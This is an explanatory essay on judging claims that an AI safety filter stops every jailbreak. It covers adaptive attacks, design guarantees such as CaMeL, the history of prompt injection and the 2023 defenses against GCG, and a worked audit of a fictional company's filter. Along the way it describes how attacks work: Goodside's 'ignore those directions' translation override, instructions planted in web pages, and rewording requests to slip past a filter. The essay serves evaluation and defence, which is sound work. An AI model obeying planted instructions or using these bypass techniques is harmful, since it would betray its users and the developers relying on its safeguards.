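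This minimum also applies only to someone who searches in the same way. The leaderboard excludes attacks that adjust to the target's responses because running them against every model would have been too expensive. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore static zeros, as defined here. They are unusually good ones, covering 1,500 attacks that worked hundreds of times on other models, but they don't show how much effort an adaptive attack would take. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

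The attack by McKenzie and colleagues suggests that adaptation can be cheap. Developing the version that succeeded on 71% of requests took 507 hours of H100 processor time, and the transferred version took 15 hours. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that is about $1,500 and $45, not counting the researchers' time. The pipeline they attacked was built from small open models, so breaking a leading commercial system could cost much more.

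Besides spending money, attackers risk being detected. Developers can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, so an attack that needs thousands of queries is riskier than one that needs 40. McKenzie and colleagues point out that their transferred attack would be harder to catch for this reason. Price also deters some attackers more than others. A teenager won't spend $14,000 on a jailbreak, but a government or a criminal group could easily afford it.

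### Guarantees by design

Developers can build a system in which some attacks can't work, as an alternative to testing more attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one such design for AI agents, CaMeL, in 2025. The agent makes its plan from the user's request before it reads any untrusted material, so planted text can't add a step. If a user asks for a summary of a recipe page, the plan is to fetch the page and summarize it. An instruction on the page to email the user's files to a stranger has no effect, because the plan has no step for sending email.

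Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their experiments because attacks on them were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In those scenarios, the design would have made every attack fail, whatever the attacker tried. If the programmers have implemented the design correctly, such a guarantee is a much better basis for a claim than 1,000 failed attacks.

Nasr and colleagues note that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce how useful the agent is. For example, if a user asks an agent to carry out whatever is on a to-do list, the agent can't plan the steps without reading the list. Developers have to either refuse such tasks or relax the rule and lose the guarantee for them. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these designs on scenarios where the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

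The guarantee also covers only what the plan controls. Text on the recipe page could still distort the summary, for instance by praising a brand of saucepan, without changing any of the agent's steps. The design doesn't protect against jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user, and the agent bases its plan on the user's request.

Image researchers found similar limits with certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), that size is typically too small to cover all the changes people can't see, and the proofs require a lot of computation. The proofs are correct, but an attacker can make a slightly larger change that is still invisible. Anyone who reads "provably secure" should therefore ask which attacks the proof rules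 out, and whether an attacker has any reason to use only those.

### What a failed attack shows

Most systems have no such proof, so the best available evidence is that capable people tried to break them and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the attackers were to break a weak system. Suppose a team would break 90% of weak systems in a week and 5% of strong ones. The team is then 9.5 times as likely to fail against a strong system as against a weak one (95% versus 10%). If it would break only 20% of weak systems, it is about 1.2 times as likely to fail against a strong one (95% versus 80%), so its failure is almost no evidence that the system is strong.

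A tester can estimate the attacking team's ability by giving it a system it should be able to break. Athalye and colleagues recommend a check of this kind for attacks on image classifiers. An attack that may change a picture without limit should fool any classifier every time, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. For a chatbot, the equivalent check is to measure how often the team's attacks succeed without the safety system.

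This check is necessary but not enough. One of the three established attacks in the *STACK* study worked well on the unprotected model and not at all on the protected one, which made the filters look strong. The researchers then broke the same filters with an attack designed for them. A better check would also test the team on a second system with a similar defense and a known weakness, to see whether they can defeat that type of defense.

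A failed automated attack is weak evidence that a system is secure. In nine of the 29 contest scenarios, the automated search found no working attack, but people succeeded in all nine. An automated attack can also fail because testers stop it too soon. When Nasr and colleagues attacked Data Sentinel with reinforcement learning, the attacking model's attempts all scored low at first, but it then found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack.

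Time limits also affect the results of human testers. Li and colleagues gave each tester 30 minutes per request, and successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. In a separate test, on a model whose training was meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge, the testers found 30 minutes too short. The researchers lifted the limit and stopped after a total of 240 hours of work, by which time the testers had recovered the knowledge for 51.2% of the questions. Under the original limit, the training would have looked more effective than it was.

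Developers know their own defenses best but have the least reason to keep attacking them. One type of adaptive attack had a reported success rate of 0% against JBShield, which looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a better attack that succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. They then proposed their own defense and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. That attack succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This is a serious test, and they report how much computation it took, which many developers don't. Still, JBShield's developers had also tried to adapt their attack, and so had most of the developers whose 13 defenses Tramèr and colleagues broke. The 7% is best read as a lower bound on the attack success rate until someone with no stake in the defense has tried to break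 it.

A report of a failed attack should let the reader judge how hard the attackers tried. It should include at least:

- what the attackers knew about the defense, and what feedback they got, such as which filter had blocked a prompt;
- how many people took part, their experience, and what they stood to gain from succeeding;
- the hours, queries and computing power they used;
- what they managed to break with the same methods, including the same system without its defense;
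- why they stopped.

An adequate report might read: "Three outside specialists with the source code spent 40 hours each and sent 9,000 queries. They broke the model without the filter in 20 minutes and last year's filter in six hours. They did not break the current filter, and they stopped because their contract ended." This invented example gives enough detail for a reader to compare the testers' effort with what a real attacker might put in. It would be more useful if it also gave success rates after one hour, ten hours and 100 hours, since a rate that is still rising when the test ends suggests that more effort would have found more successful attacks.

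Tramèr and colleagues would also report the attacks that didn't work. They suspect that developers test their defenses badly partly because published attacks show only the final, successful version, not how the attackers arrived at it. With a list of failed ideas, the next team can avoid spending time on them, and an experienced reader may notice that an obvious idea is missing.

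## Who was first: establishing priority for a safety method

Some developers who report zero successful attacks also say that nobody had achieved this before. This is a priority claim, meaning a claim to have been first with an idea, method or result. It needs more evidence than the score does because it is also a claim about everyone else's work.

Scientists have fought over priority for centuries. The sociologist Robert K. Merton devoted his presidential address of August 28, 1957, "Priorities in Scientific Discovery", to the subject, according to the American Sociological Association's *Robert K. Merton*. Merton noticed that even modest scientists got into these disputes, and that friends with nothing to gain often fought on their behalf, so vanity was a poor explanation. In his account, scientists give their findings away by publishing them and keep only the recognition for having made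 them. That recognition is for originality, so the person who comes second may get very little.

A company selling a safety system may want customers and patents as well as recognition, so "we were first" can refer to several different achievements.

### Five ways to be first

Suppose someone improves the homework tutor by adding a second AI model, which reads each reply and removes any answers before the pupil sees them. Five different people could be first with some part of this:

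- **The idea.** A teacher suggests on a forum that a second model could check the replies.
- **A working method.** A programmer builds the checker and shows it removing answers.
- **A measured result.** A researcher tries 100 tricks on the tutor and reports that none worked.
- **The name.** A blogger calls the technique "answer screening", and other people adopt the term.
- **The legal right.** A company applies for a patent that covers the checker.

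The researcher's result of zero doesn't show that the researcher invented the checker, and the teacher's post doesn't show that the checker would work. If the post was public before the company applied for the patent, it may prevent the company from getting it.

### What each kind of record proves

A dated record can show that a text or file existed by a certain time, but not that the method works, because a false description can be dated as reliably as a true one.

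AI researchers often publish first on arXiv, a public repository where papers usually appear before peer review. Its help page *Submission Version Availability* explains that each submission is date-stamped when the submitter clicks the final button, and that public versions are permanent. Authors can edit a paper before its public announcement without creating a new version, but according to *Submission Guidelines* the stamp then shows the time of the final submission. *Availability of submissions* notes that nobody can back-date a paper's identifier, though the month in it may be later than the month of submission. The date printed on the PDF is less reliable because it may only show when software last generated the file.

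A result dates from the earliest version of a paper that contains it, so a reader has to check the old versions. *LLM Self Defense*, a paper about having a model check its own answers for harm, first appeared on August 14, 2023. The claim that the method cut the attack success rate to "virtually 0" on two models is in a later version's abstract but not in the first version's. Someone who combined the latest text with the earliest date would conclude that the researchers had announced a near-zero rate in August.

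Other repositories give each deposit a DOI, a permanent identifier for a document or dataset. The date displayed beside the DOI may not be independent evidence. Figshare's *How to edit the publication dates on your item* explains how depositors can change the online publication date on the public record. The agency that registers the DOI keeps its own record of the registration date, which is a better date to use.

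Dates in code are even easier to fake. Most programmers record changes with Git, and each recorded change, or commit, carries dates from the author's own computer, which the author can set to any day. Each commit also contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old commit alters all the later fingerprints, but an author can rebuild the whole history with false dates in minutes. A copy that someone else made at the time is much stronger evidence, as is the hosting company's log of when the code arrived.

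To establish priority while keeping a method secret, a developer can publish a hash of the file that describes it, as with a secret test set. In 1676 the physicist Robert Hooke used an anagram for the same purpose, publishing the scrambled letters of his law of springs two years before the solution. But a developer could publish hashes of 100 speculative designs and later reveal only the one that worked, so the reader needs to know how many hashes the developer published. The hash also doesn't identify the file's author.

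In patent law, the priority date is usually the day the first application was filed. The applicant can file a fuller application within 12 months and keep the earlier date, but only for what the first application already described. Examiners decide whether the invention is new and not obvious, and whether the application explains how to make and use it. They don't run jailbreak benchmarks, so a granted patent isn't evidence of an attack success rate. Applications normally stay secret for 18 months, so a search can miss recent ones.

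Someone who discovers a weakness may report it privately to the company that can fix it. If the company confirms when it received the report, that is good evidence of the date, but it doesn't mean the company agreed with the report or tested it.

### What conferences count as concurrent work

Research conferences need rules for papers that appear at almost the same time, because authors can't compare their work with papers they had no chance to read. The rules at three major AI conferences differ, as the table shows. The ICLR rule comes from its 2026 reviewer guide, and the 2026 NeurIPS rule comes from the conference handbook. ACL, the main organization for research on computers and language, applies its rule to its own conferences.

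| Conference | Work that counts as concurrent | Papers without peer review |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Published in the two months before the deadline | No duty to compare, however old they are |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Online after March 1, 2026 | Same date as for other papers |
| ACL | Less than three months old at the deadline | Same period, but authors may be excused for not knowing of them |

Suppose a paper about a new filter appeared on arXiv six months before the submission deadline and has never been peer reviewed. At ICLR, a later paper about a similar filter wouldn't have to include a comparison of the two. At ACL, it would in principle, although reviewers should give it the benefit of the doubt if the earlier paper is little known. At NeurIPS, the earlier paper would count as prior work if it came out before March 1.

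NeurIPS treats any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, whatever its date, and ACL also requires authors to credit their influences, however recent. Both expect authors to cite and discuss concurrent work as far as feasible.

These rules settle what reviewers may hold against a paper, not who was first. A method can count as concurrent even if it appeared six weeks after another group's, so acceptance at a conference is weak support for a priority claim. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes reviewing for ACL conferences, tells reviewers who consider a contribution not novel to name highly similar work published at least three months before the deadline. If reviewers name no such work, they may have missed it.

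### Who discovered prompt injection?

In 2022, developers building on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, usually joined their instructions and the user's text into one prompt. Riley Goodside, who was experimenting with GPT-3 prompts, showed publicly that the user's text could override the instructions. In his example, GPT-3 was instructed to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence said to ignore those directions and output "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) traced the story back to Goodside's tweet, but the security company Preamble has an earlier claim to the discovery.

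| Date in 2022 | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| May 3 | Preamble reports the weakness to OpenAI | The company's copy of its email |
| September 5 | Preamble's researchers post a paper | Date stamp on arXiv |
| September 11 or 12 | Goodside posts examples on Twitter | Copies of the tweet |
| September 12 | Simon Willison proposes the name "prompt injection" | Dated blog post |
| September 22 | Preamble makes its report public | The company's website |

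The evidence for the May date is Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). It describes an email about attacks on classification tasks, in which GPT-3 sorts texts into categories, and an acknowledgment from OpenAI within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day. OpenAI's own records could confirm all this, and would be better evidence than copies from Preamble, since Preamble wants the credit.

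Preamble has also changed the web page since it made the report public. The page links to an article dated December 5, 2022, more than two months after September 22, and the current version displays a date in March 2026. An older version lists another message to OpenAI, on May 19, about ways to reduce the risk. Preamble has since removed that entry. The September date clearly doesn't apply to the page's present wording, though none of this suggests that the May email is a forgery.

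*Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022) is easier to date. It has only one version, so the September 5 date applies to all of it, and it was public about a week before Goodside's examples. The paper reported a major vulnerability in GPT-3 and tested it on other models. Its abstract focuses on models misclassifying text, which is narrower than the general point that planted text can take over an application.

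The date of Goodside's tweet depends on where the reader is. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) wrote on September 12 that Goodside had posted the examples "yesterday", but the AI Incident Database's copy of the article (2022) dates the tweet September 12. Time zones probably explain the difference, since a tweet sent on the evening of September 11 in California is dated September 12 in London. This doesn't change who was first here, but it could if two claims were closer in time.

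Willison's post also shows that parts of a blog post can be newer than the date at the top. It describes a Twitter bot released on September 15 and includes an update from April 2023. It lists the paper by Branch and colleagues as further reading, but the same section mentions two posts Willison wrote later that week, so the list doesn't show that Willison knew of the paper when proposing the name.

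Based on these records, Preamble was the first known to have found the weakness, and its researchers published the earliest public document listed here. Goodside's examples brought the weakness to wide attention, and Willison named it. Preamble's claim is consistent with most of this. In *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class*, the company credits Willison with the name and claims the discovery, the disclosure and a strategy for preventing the attack.

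A claim to have been first with a prevention strategy needs separate evidence. Preamble describes dividing the model's input into "trusted" and "untrusted" tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. On September 12, Willison similarly suggested sending instructions and data to the model separately, but admitted to having no idea how feasible that was. By April 2023, Willison considered it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time. Preamble may well have had the idea first, but that does not show it had the first working defense.

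The answer also depends on what "prompt injection" means, because someone could be first with one form of the attack and not another. Goodside's examples put the hostile instruction in text submitted for translation. In a 2023 paper, Greshake and colleagues described attackers who plant instructions on web pages or in emails for an assistant to find later, and called this indirect prompt injection.

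### Four jailbreak defenses in six weeks

On July 27, 2023, researchers published GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters to a harmful request. Four papers describing defenses appeared on arXiv between August 27 and October 5, and two of them claimed to be first in some respect.

Alon and Kamfonas posted *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* on August 27. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the successive tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

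perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. A string of random-looking characters might average 1 in 5,000, which gives a perplexity of 5,000. GCG strings also have high perplexity, so a filter can block prompts whose perplexity is too high. Alon and Kamfonas found that some unusual but innocent prompts also had high perplexity, so they trained a classifier that used the prompt's length as well.

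Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues followed on September 1 with *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They tested several simple methods, including filtering prompts by perplexity, rewording them, and breaking them into different tokens.

On September 6, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues posted *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their method, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a set limit, and runs a safety filter on what remains after each step. If an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a harmful request, the original request reappears after 15 steps. The method is guaranteed to catch the attack, but only if the filter recognizes the original request and the added string is no longer than the limit.

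Robey, Wong and colleagues posted *SmoothLLM*, the last of the four, on October 5. The method makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and sends them all to the model. The system uses a majority vote to decide whether to treat the attempt as a jailbreak. Random changes tend to break GCG strings but usually leave the request intelligible to the model.

Kumar and colleagues called erase-and-check "the first framework to defend against adversarial prompts with verifiable safety guarantees". This claim specifies what was new, and none of the other papers discussed here contradicts it, since SmoothLLM's own guarantees came a month later. Robey and colleagues called SmoothLLM "the first algorithm designed to mitigate jailbreaking attacks on LLMs" (large language models). That claim is much broader and hard to defend as written, because the three other papers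 had appeared 39, 34 and 29 days earlier, and *LLM Self Defense* was older still.

At least one earlier defense also appeared outside arXiv. In June 2023, Yueqi Xie and colleagues posted a preprint on another server, Research Square, about a method designed to mitigate jailbreaks by adding a reminder to behave responsibly to each ChatGPT prompt. They reported that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 67.21% to 19.34%.

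The broad claim is hard to defend even on a narrow reading, because blocking an attack is surely one way to mitigate it, and erase-and-check is an algorithm by any ordinary definition. A narrow reading would exclude a perplexity filter because it detects attacks, a reminder because it is hardly an algorithm, and the work of Kumar and colleagues because they wrote of "adversarial prompts" where Robey and colleagues wrote of "jailbreaking". A claim to be the first to defend against jailbreaks with randomly altered copies of the prompt would have been easier to support and more informative about the method.

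None of this suggests that Robey and colleagues copied anyone. A paper like theirs usually takes more than a month, so they had probably started before most of the others appeared. Under ACL's current rule, all three other papers in the group would count as concurrent with a submission on October 5. The rule would excuse Robey and colleagues from detailed comparisons, but it wouldn't make the word "first" accurate.

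### First to reach zero

"First to reach zero" is a claim about both priority and a score, so it fails if either part is wrong. Supporting it requires a valid score of zero, a fixed test and a search for earlier results.

If the judge missed a successful attack, the developer never reached zero, and priority goes to whoever reached it next. A developer whose only claim was to the first zero therefore loses any claim to priority. Someone who was first with an idea can't lose priority this way. Hooke would still have been first to publish the law of springs if his measurements had been poor.

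A valid result of zero successful attacks may still be due to luck, whether it comes from one of several research groups or one of several versions of a filter. Suppose groups publish defenses one after another, each defense truly lets through 2% of attacks, and each group runs an independent test with 100 prompts. On average, the seventh or eighth group to publish would be the first to report zero, although its defense was no better than the others.

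The test also has to be the same for everyone. Five benchmarks, ten attacks, four judges and three limits on the number of attempts can be combined into 600 different tests, and each could have its own first system to report zero successful attacks. A developer who chooses the combination after seeing the results can probably find one on which nobody else has reported zero, perhaps because nobody else has tried it. Being first on an established test means more, especially if several other groups had tried to reach zero and failed.

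Even on a fixed test, a program that refuses everything or a model with no added defense may have stopped every adversarial prompt earlier. A claim to be first therefore needs a limit on refusals of harmless requests and a comparison with the undefended model.

The first defense to report a zero success rate for one attack may not be the better defense against jailbreaks in general. In September 2023, Jain and colleagues reported that none of the GCG attacks they tried got past the perplexity filter. A month later, SmoothLLM's abstract reported attack success rates below one percentage point on several models. The filter has priority if we go by the date of the first reported zero. But a perplexity filter is unlikely to stop a fluent request for a play in which someone gives away the answers, because such a request is ordinary English.

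The search for earlier results is the part that outsiders can most easily repeat, if the developer reports which repositories and leaderboards it searched, with which terms and on what date. Search terms are especially hard to choose for new ideas, which may not yet have a standard name. Before September 12, 2022, a search for "prompt injection" would probably not have found the paper by Branch and colleagues, which has "handcrafted adversarial examples" in its title. A search limited to arXiv would have missed the self-reminder preprint.

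No search can find results that companies keep private, so a developer can at most establish that it was first to publish. If the search was reasonable, "the first published zero we could find on this test" is a fair claim. The claim is also easy to correct, since a single earlier result would disprove it.

### When someone else was first

It would be wrong to dismiss a safety method because another came first. A customer who needs to stop jailbreaks has no reason to choose the oldest defense over one that blocks more attacks with fewer false alarms. Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM both came after the perplexity filter, but they work differently and may suit different systems.

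Repeating someone else's test is often more useful to the public than a new method, because a report of zero successful attacks is hard to trust when only the method's developers have seen the result. Reviewing rules partly reflect this. ACL Rolling Review counts reproductions and reimplementations of earlier work as legitimate contributions, and ICLR tells reviewers that a paper need not have the best results to be valuable.

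Independent discovery is also common. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's 1961 hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning that several people make them or would have made them. Merton thought the discoveries that needed explaining were those made only once. The defenses of 2023 fit this pattern, since a widely publicized attack gave many groups the same problem at the same time. On this view, similar defenses would have appeared within months whoever came first.

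When two groups independently find the same weakness, each finding helps confirm the other. This is less true of defenses, because several groups may choose the same obvious approach and test it in the same inadequate way. Most of the image classifier defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined shared one weakness, and the number of groups that had chosen the same approach was no evidence that it worked.

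To show that a discovery was independent, researchers need records from before the other group published, such as dated drafts or emails to colleagues. Publishing later doesn't prove that a group copied. Even the group that published first may have copied, because people also share ideas in talks and in papers under review. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to use ideas from submissions in their own work until those ideas are public and the authors have granted permission.

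Some claims to be first can't be checked because too little has been disclosed. A company might announce that it has a method against all jailbreaks and withhold the details for security reasons. If it publishes a method two years later, outsiders can't tell whether it is the same one the company had when it made the announcement. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) once restricted updates to preprints before submission deadlines, partly to stop "flag planting", in which researchers post a placeholder early to claim a topic and add the substance later.

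Patent law requires an application to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. A similar standard would be useful for safety methods, requiring enough detail for another team to build the system and repeat the test. A less detailed announcement can give its makers priority for announcing the method, and perhaps for the general idea, but not for a working method.

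Secrecy is sometimes justified, though, and credit shouldn't depend on haste. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's procedures for responsible disclosure. Preamble kept its report to OpenAI private for 142 days, during which Goodside's examples and Willison's name for the attack became public. If only publication counted, researchers who give a company time to fix a weakness would risk losing credit to someone who posts it at once.

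A developer with a secret defense can protect its claim to priority without helping attackers. It can give the full description and the code to an independent tester, publish a hash of both, and let the tester confirm the date and the results. Outsiders would have to trust the tester until the developer releases the method. They could then check it against the hash and rerun the test themselves.

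## One claim checked from start to finish

Suppose a company announces that its filter is "the first to reach 0% ASR on three benchmarks". The company and its filter's test results are fictional, but the benchmarks, overlap counts and named studies are real. The company sent AdvBench's 520 requests, HarmBench's 200 standard requests and JailbreakBench's 100 misuse requests through the filter once each, and a keyword rule counted no successes. If the 820 trials were independent, that result would put the upper bound on the true success rate at 0.36%.

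The quickest and least expensive checks should come first, because any of them may settle the matter. Hiring a skilled team to attack the filter could cost thousands of dollars, which would be wasted if an afternoon of reading old responses could refute the claim.

### Questions by email

The announcement omits the filter's version, the model behind it, the attacks, what the attacker knew, the date and the success rate without the filter. The company replies that on October 5 it tested version 1.3 of the filter, placed in front of an open model with a moderate randomness setting and a limit of 150 tokens per response. It sent every request unchanged, with no jailbreak, and never tested the model without the filter.

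An answer with stated gaps can still be useful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a comparison of seven models, gives its sampling settings and the version of the software that ran its judge. It also states that it took one response per prompt, set no random seed and did not record which software version generated the responses, so readers know that repeating the experiment may give different numbers.

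The limit on response length is easy to overlook. JailbreakBench's default is 150 tokens, while Golchin and Wetter allowed 4,096. A model that starts with a long warning and then gives instructions might look safe if its response is cut off at 150 tokens. However, Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that the measured success rate falls as models write longer responses, possibly because judges make different errors on long texts.

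The missing test of the model alone matters more. *CCFC* (2025) reports that Llama 2 with no added defense scored 0% on AdvBench under a keyword rule, although GCG attacks on it succeeded 32% of the time. A defense can even make matters worse: in the comparison of seven models, rewording each prompt raised the success rate against Mistral 7B. The company agrees to run the 820 requests without the filter. Until the results arrive, it can say only this:

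> We tried 820 plain harmful requests once each against version 1.3 of our filter, placed in front of this model, and none got through, according to a keyword rule.

### Reading the saved responses

The company saved its responses, so a tester can score them again without access to the filter. When Chao and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 300 examples, a keyword rule matched the human labels on only 56.0%, while Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 each matched them on more than 90%. The tester chooses Llama 3 70B and plants 60 known harmful answers among the responses, of which the model identifies 57.

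Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SAFETYEDIT* that GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, declined to score some harmful responses. A tester who drops unscored responses may be dropping successful attacks, so people should read the unscored responses.

Only 118 of the 820 responses need to be read, because the other 702 are the fixed message that the filter returns for every request it blocks. Two people read all 118 in an afternoon and find no harmful help, which confirms the figure of zero.

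Without the filter, the model gave harmful answers to 31 of the 820 requests, or 3.8%, and refused or deflected the rest. The filter blocked all 31. That result is still consistent with the filter missing up to 9% of the requests that the model would answer, so it supports a much weaker claim about the filter alone than about the filter and model together.

The tester also needs the company to run JailbreakBench's 100 harmless counterparts. The model refuses 12 of them alone and 19 with the filter. Both figures are necessary, because models differ so much before anyone adds a defense: Chao and colleagues found that Vicuna refused 9% of these requests and Llama 2 more than 60%. The company can now drop the keyword rule from its claim, but it has to add the comparison:

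> With our filter, the model gave no harmful answers to 820 plain harmful requests. Without it, the model gave 31. The filter raises refusals of harmless requests from 12 in 100 to 19 in 100.

### From 820 requests to 480

The three benchmarks contain fewer than 820 different requests, and anyone can work out roughly how many. Golchin and Wetter merged near-duplicates and were left with 207 AdvBench requests, while all 200 of HarmBench's remained. By JailbreakBench's own list, 18 of its requests came from AdvBench. Ke and colleagues removed nine HarmBench requests because they overlapped with JailbreakBench. The combined count is therefore:

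207 + 200 + 100 − 18 − 9 = 480

| Way of counting | Distinct requests | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every request in the announcement | 820 | 0.36% |
| Near-duplicates within AdvBench merged | 507 | 0.59% |
| Known overlaps between benchmarks also removed | 480 | 0.62% |
| All 27 JailbreakBench requests from TDC or HarmBench treated as copies | 462 | 0.65% |
| AdvBench counted as 58 aims, known overlaps removed | 331 | 0.90% |

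Nine overlaps seems low, since JailbreakBench attributes 27 requests to the Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC) or HarmBench. Some of the 27 may come from the competition alone, or someone may have edited the wording. Using 27 instead of nine would hardly change the bound. HarmBench also modeled some of its requests on AdvBench, which the formula doesn't account for, so 480 may be slightly too high.

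Duplicates inflated the company's count by about 70%, but removing them less than doubles the bound. They matter much less to this claim than the absence of any jailbreaks. The company should replace "820" with "480 distinct" and can keep the rest of its wording for now.

### The training data and the test log

Next, the company supplies a list of its training data and a log of its test runs. This takes some staff time and may embarrass the company. A search for exact and reworded copies finds none of the 480 requests in the training data.

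According to the log, the engineers used 41 of HarmBench's requests to set the filter's blocking threshold. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) explains that the 200 standard requests consist of 159 for testing and 41 for validation. It used the 41 to choose its settings and reported its main results on the 159. The company was entitled to use the 41 in the same way, but it then wrongly counted them as test results. Without them, 439 distinct requests remain.

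The log also lists twelve versions of the filter. After each run, the engineers learned only whether the total was zero, and they stopped at the first zero. Correcting for twelve versions raises the bound calculated from 439 requests to 1.2%, more than three times the original figure.

> With the twelfth version of our filter, the model gave no harmful answers to 439 distinct plain requests that we had not used to set the filter's threshold.

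### New requests and a paid attack

An outside tester spends three weeks writing 300 new requests that match the old ones in topic, tone and length. The company sees none of them before the test. The model answers 12 of them (4.0%) without the filter and none with it. Without the filter, it answered 3.8% of the old requests, so the new ones seem about as difficult.

The upper bound from this test is 0.99%, which is lower than the 1.2% that remained of the original claim. The 300 requests that the company had never seen therefore support a stronger claim than the 820 public ones. They still provide little evidence about the filter itself, which had only 12 harmful answers to prevent and could be missing up to 22% of such cases. The tester could learn more about the filter from the same requests by putting it in front of a model that rarely refuses.

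So far, nobody has tried to get past the filter. The simplest attack is to repeat a request until the model answers. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B with 160 plain requests, generating up to 50 responses to each at a very high randomness setting. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests, although some of those requests were ones a model should answer. Repetition won't help against the company's filter, because the filter checks only the request and gives the same result every time. A filter that checks the answers could make a mistake on any of the 50.

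The company therefore pays $12,000 for two specialists to spend 40 hours each attacking the filter. They have a full description of the filter and learn whether it blocked each prompt. To check their ability, they first attack the model alone and succeed on all 30 test requests. With the filter on, they succeed on 22 of the 30. The first success takes 90 minutes. Most of the successes come from removing openly criminal wording, the same weakness that Golchin and Wetter found in models without a filter.

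This rules out any claim that the filter is robust. It doesn't contradict the result on plain requests, which may matter to a customer whose users rarely try to disguise what they want.

### Checking "first"

A search for earlier results takes only a few hours, but it makes sense to do it last, because nobody knows which earlier results would compete with the score until its wording is final.

Published results already weaken the claim to be "first". In tests by Golchin and Wetter, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no filter added, gave no harmful answers to the 207 AdvBench requests and one each to the 200 HarmBench requests. In 2024, Chao and colleagues tried a popular jailbreak template on all 100 JailbreakBench requests, and it failed every time against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. None of these results shows a model giving zero harmful answers across all three benchmarks, so they don't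 strictly refute the company's claim, but they suggest that its achievement was mainly to run the three tests together.

The company first posted its paper on October 12, but the zero appears only in the second version, dated November 3. The search finds a preprint from a rival, posted on October 18, that reports zero on the same three benchmarks, also with plain requests and a keyword judge. The company has to give up "first". Its claim survives in this form:

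> In an outside test of version 1.3 of our filter, the model gave no harmful answers to 300 new, openly worded harmful requests. Without the filter, it gave 12. The filter raises refusals of harmless requests from 12 in 100 to 19 in 100. Two specialists who knew its design got past it on 22 of 30 requests in 80 hours of work.

### A different afternoon's reading

Now suppose the two people reading the 118 unblocked responses had found 14 that gave real harmful help. One begins "I'm sorry you're having trouble with this" and then gives the help requested. Another says "I can't stress enough how important it is to wear gloves". The keyword rule had misclassified both as refusals.

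The success rate is then 14 in 820, or 1.7%. The company never reached zero, so its claim to be first also fails, regardless of the dates. The checker can stop here without paying for new requests or specialists.

The filter may still be worth using. If the model alone would have answered 45 of the requests, the filter stopped 31 of them, and the company could truthfully report that the share answered fell from 5.5% to 1.7%. If its engineers then wrote rules against the 14 failures, the company would need to test the filter on new requests before it could claim a rate of zero.

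### What developers should report

Official guidance on reporting AI tests is still developing and only partly covers claims like this one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment as a draft until March 31, 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing of safeguards, including automated tests of refusals. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* is more relevant and sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan.

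The most useful general source is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED). It recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the method, the system's settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. The list below applies this advice to a claim of zero successful attacks. The last column is for an outsider who can't run the safety system.

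| What to report | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the test and the kind of user or attacker it represents | Whether the test fits the claim |
| Versions of the model and filter, settings, response limit and date | Little |
| Source of the requests and the number left after merging duplicates | The whole count, if the requests are public |
| Attacks, attempts per request and what the attacker knew | Whether the description is complete |
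| Judge's instructions, its accuracy on this system and the number of unscored responses | The scoring, if the developer publishes the responses |
| Success rate on the same requests without the safety system | The rate, if the underlying model is public |
| Refusals of harmless requests, with and without the safety system | The rate without it, if the model is public |
| Upper bound and the number of trials behind it | The arithmetic |
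| Training data, and any data used to set thresholds | Overlap with public data sources |
| Log of every version tested and what the developers saw | Little |
| Result on new requests, and who wrote them | Whether the writers have known ties to the developer |
| Adaptive test: skills, hours, budget, successes and reason for stopping | Whether the effort was serious, if the testers confirm it |
| Who paid for each test and who could stop publication | Public contracts and statements |
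| For "first": the dated version, and where and how the developer searched | Nearly everything |

Some of this information could help attackers. ISED advises withholding adversarial methods and sensitive test data from the public, sharing them with trusted parties where appropriate, and describing in general terms how the test was built. It also recommends keeping part of a benchmark private to limit contamination. The numbers in the list can nearly always be public.

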